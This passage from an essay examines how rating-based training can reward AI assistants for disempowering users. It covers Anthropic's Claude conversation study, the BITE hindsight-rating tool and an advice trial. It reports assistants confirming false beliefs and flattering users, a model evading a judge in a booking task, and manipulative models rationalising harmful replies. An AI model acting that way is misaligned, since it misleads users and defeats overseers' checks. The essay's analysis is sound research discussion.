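The best evidence from ordinary use comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower users, which they define as distorting users' beliefs, replacing their value judgements, or leading them to act in ways that don't fit their values. Examples include Claude confirming that a user's family is spying on them, declaring a partner toxic, and writing every message to a romantic interest.

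Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, treating each rating as a judgement of the whole conversation. The table shows how the share of thumbs-up ratings compared with the average for all rated conversations.

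| What was distorted | Conversations with a moderate or severe risk | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

This looks like the shopping study in real life, with people approving at first and regretting it after they act. But the method itself produces part of the pattern, because the signs that a distorted action had happened often included the user's own regret, such as saying a message "wasn't me", and people who express regret will naturally give worse ratings. The comparison also can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The finding that risky conversations get above-average ratings doesn't have the first problem, and it held across topics.

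A hindsight rating can correct only the mistakes that the user discovers, so later ratings won't fully solve the problem. People in the top row had come to believe something false and were still pleased, because they had not yet found out that it was false.

A reward model can be less of a problem than raw approval. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness pick the best. Its choices were about as disempowering as replies picked at random, so the model didn't favor disempowering replies, as users seem to, but it didn't reduce them either.

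### Asking again later

The most direct way to address this problem is to ask the user again later. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that does this. It asks for a rating after conversations on topics such as travel, shopping and job applications, then monitors the user's Gmail for a related message. When one arrives, BITE shows the user the old conversation and asks for a new rating.

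Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of them received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust ratings changed 40 times, 32 of them downward. Relying on ChatGPT, one participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it had been repealed.

The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but it wouldn't be after a correction for testing five qualities. The study had no group that rated twice without a triggering email, and one participant said that the repeated questions had made them more critical of the assistant. Over two thirds of the conversations were about homework, where a related email may be little help in judging whether the advice was good.

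The drawbacks are easier to see than the benefits. At BITE's response rate of 39%, collecting the 144 ratings needed to estimate the value of a clarifying question for one user would take about 370 conversations, or seven years at one a week. The missing ratings can also bias the results. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who regrets taking an assistant's advice may never return to say so. If 30% of users regret following some advice, but only 20% of them answer the second question, compared with 50% of satisfied users, regret appears in only 15% of the answers.

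Privacy is another problem, because the system has to detect when the consequences arrive. BITE keeps the browsing history on the user's computer and asks permission each time before sharing the part between the two ratings. It still has to read conversations and emails to match them, and its matching is crude: two texts match only if more than half of all their different words appear in both. If the nurse's conversation contained 600 different words, an interview invitation with 80 could never match it. A better matching model could recognize the invitation, but it would need to interpret more of her mail.

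### Measuring results and setting limits

Instead of getting a second opinion, a developer could measure what happened, such as whether the nurse got the interview. But that depends on the other applicants as well as the letter, so one result is almost no evidence of how good one conversation was. If better help raised the chance of an interview from 30% to 35%, a developer would need about 1,400 applications, half with each kind of help, for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

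Results can still show that users approved of advice that didn't benefit them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 2,302 people in Britain, some of whom discussed a personal matter, such as health or careers, with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of that group, 75% reported following its advice, and 60% said they did so even when the problem was serious and the advice was high-stakes, but it did not improve their well-being. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* explains that the researchers asked about well-being straight after the conversation and again two weeks later. The trial shows that a developer can't treat following advice as proof that it helped, though it doesn't show that the advice was bad, because a single conversation may be too small to change something as broad as well-being.

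The remaining option is to limit what approval can reward. A developer might ignore a thumbs-up when a judge finds a false claim in the conversation, or leave ratings of relationship advice out of training. The first approach can fail, as it did in Williams and colleagues' booking task, where the model switched to behaviour that the judge didn't catch. Limits can also be too strict. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that making a model less responsive to users can make it less reliable if it also stops responding to good reasons. For example, the assistant was right to give in when the nurse pointed out that her paragraph was missing.

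| Reply to the problem | Delay | Privacy | Lost responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated consequences | None for the user | No new data about the user | None, but the simulator may be wrong |
| A later rating | Days to months | The system must notice when the outcome arrives | Many, and perhaps mostly from people with regrets |
| Actual results | As long as the result takes | Access to the result itself | Everyone whose result goes unrecorded |
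| Limits on what approval can reward | None | A judge reads the conversation | Some approval that the assistant deserved |

For factual advice with outcomes that can be checked, simulating the consequences seems to give the most benefit for the effort, along with collecting enough later ratings to find where the simulator is wrong. For personal advice, no simulator has been shown to be reliable enough, and leaving immediate approval out of the reward is probably safer than trying to correct it.

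### Overriding the user

All of these measures give less weight to what users say at the end of a conversation, and some people will find that paternalistic. Anthropic notes that the users in its study actively asked for verdicts and scripts and usually accepted them without much resistance. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, and that the high ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer. They also argue that an assistant disempowers users if it replaces their values with its own, even with good intentions.

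When Williams and colleagues had their manipulative models write out their reasoning, the models almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. An assistant trained to pursue people's welfare against their stated wishes could justify harmful replies the same way.

Hindsight ratings avoid much of the objection because the user remains the judge. Many of the shoppers changed their minds when they learned that the television didn't have 8K resolution, but nobody told them that they ought to want it. A developer can correct a rating for a false claim about a product without taking a position on what the buyer should value. By the same standard, if the nurse knows that her letter is only fair and gives a 7 because the assistant was pleasant to work with, her 7 should stand. If she gives it because the assistant told her that the letter was outstanding, the developer has good reason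 to discount it.

The objection is harder to answer when users never find out, like the people who were happy with their false beliefs. A developer who wants to discourage such conversations has to rely on the view of someone other than the user about what is true. That seems justified when an assistant confirms a delusion, and Sharma and colleagues put immediate safety ahead of empowerment when a user is in an acute crisis. It's much less clear that it's justified when an assistant gives a verdict on someone's marriage. In that case the assistant can lay out the considerations and say what it doesn't know without deciding for the user.

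*Position* (2026), which calls for optimizing language models for well-being, argues that serving people well sometimes requires discomfort and disagreement. Later ratings can support this if users come to appreciate a warning they didn't welcome at first. But some users will resent the warning just as much a month later, and the developer then has to decide whether the assistant should keep giving such warnings without any favourable ratings from those users.
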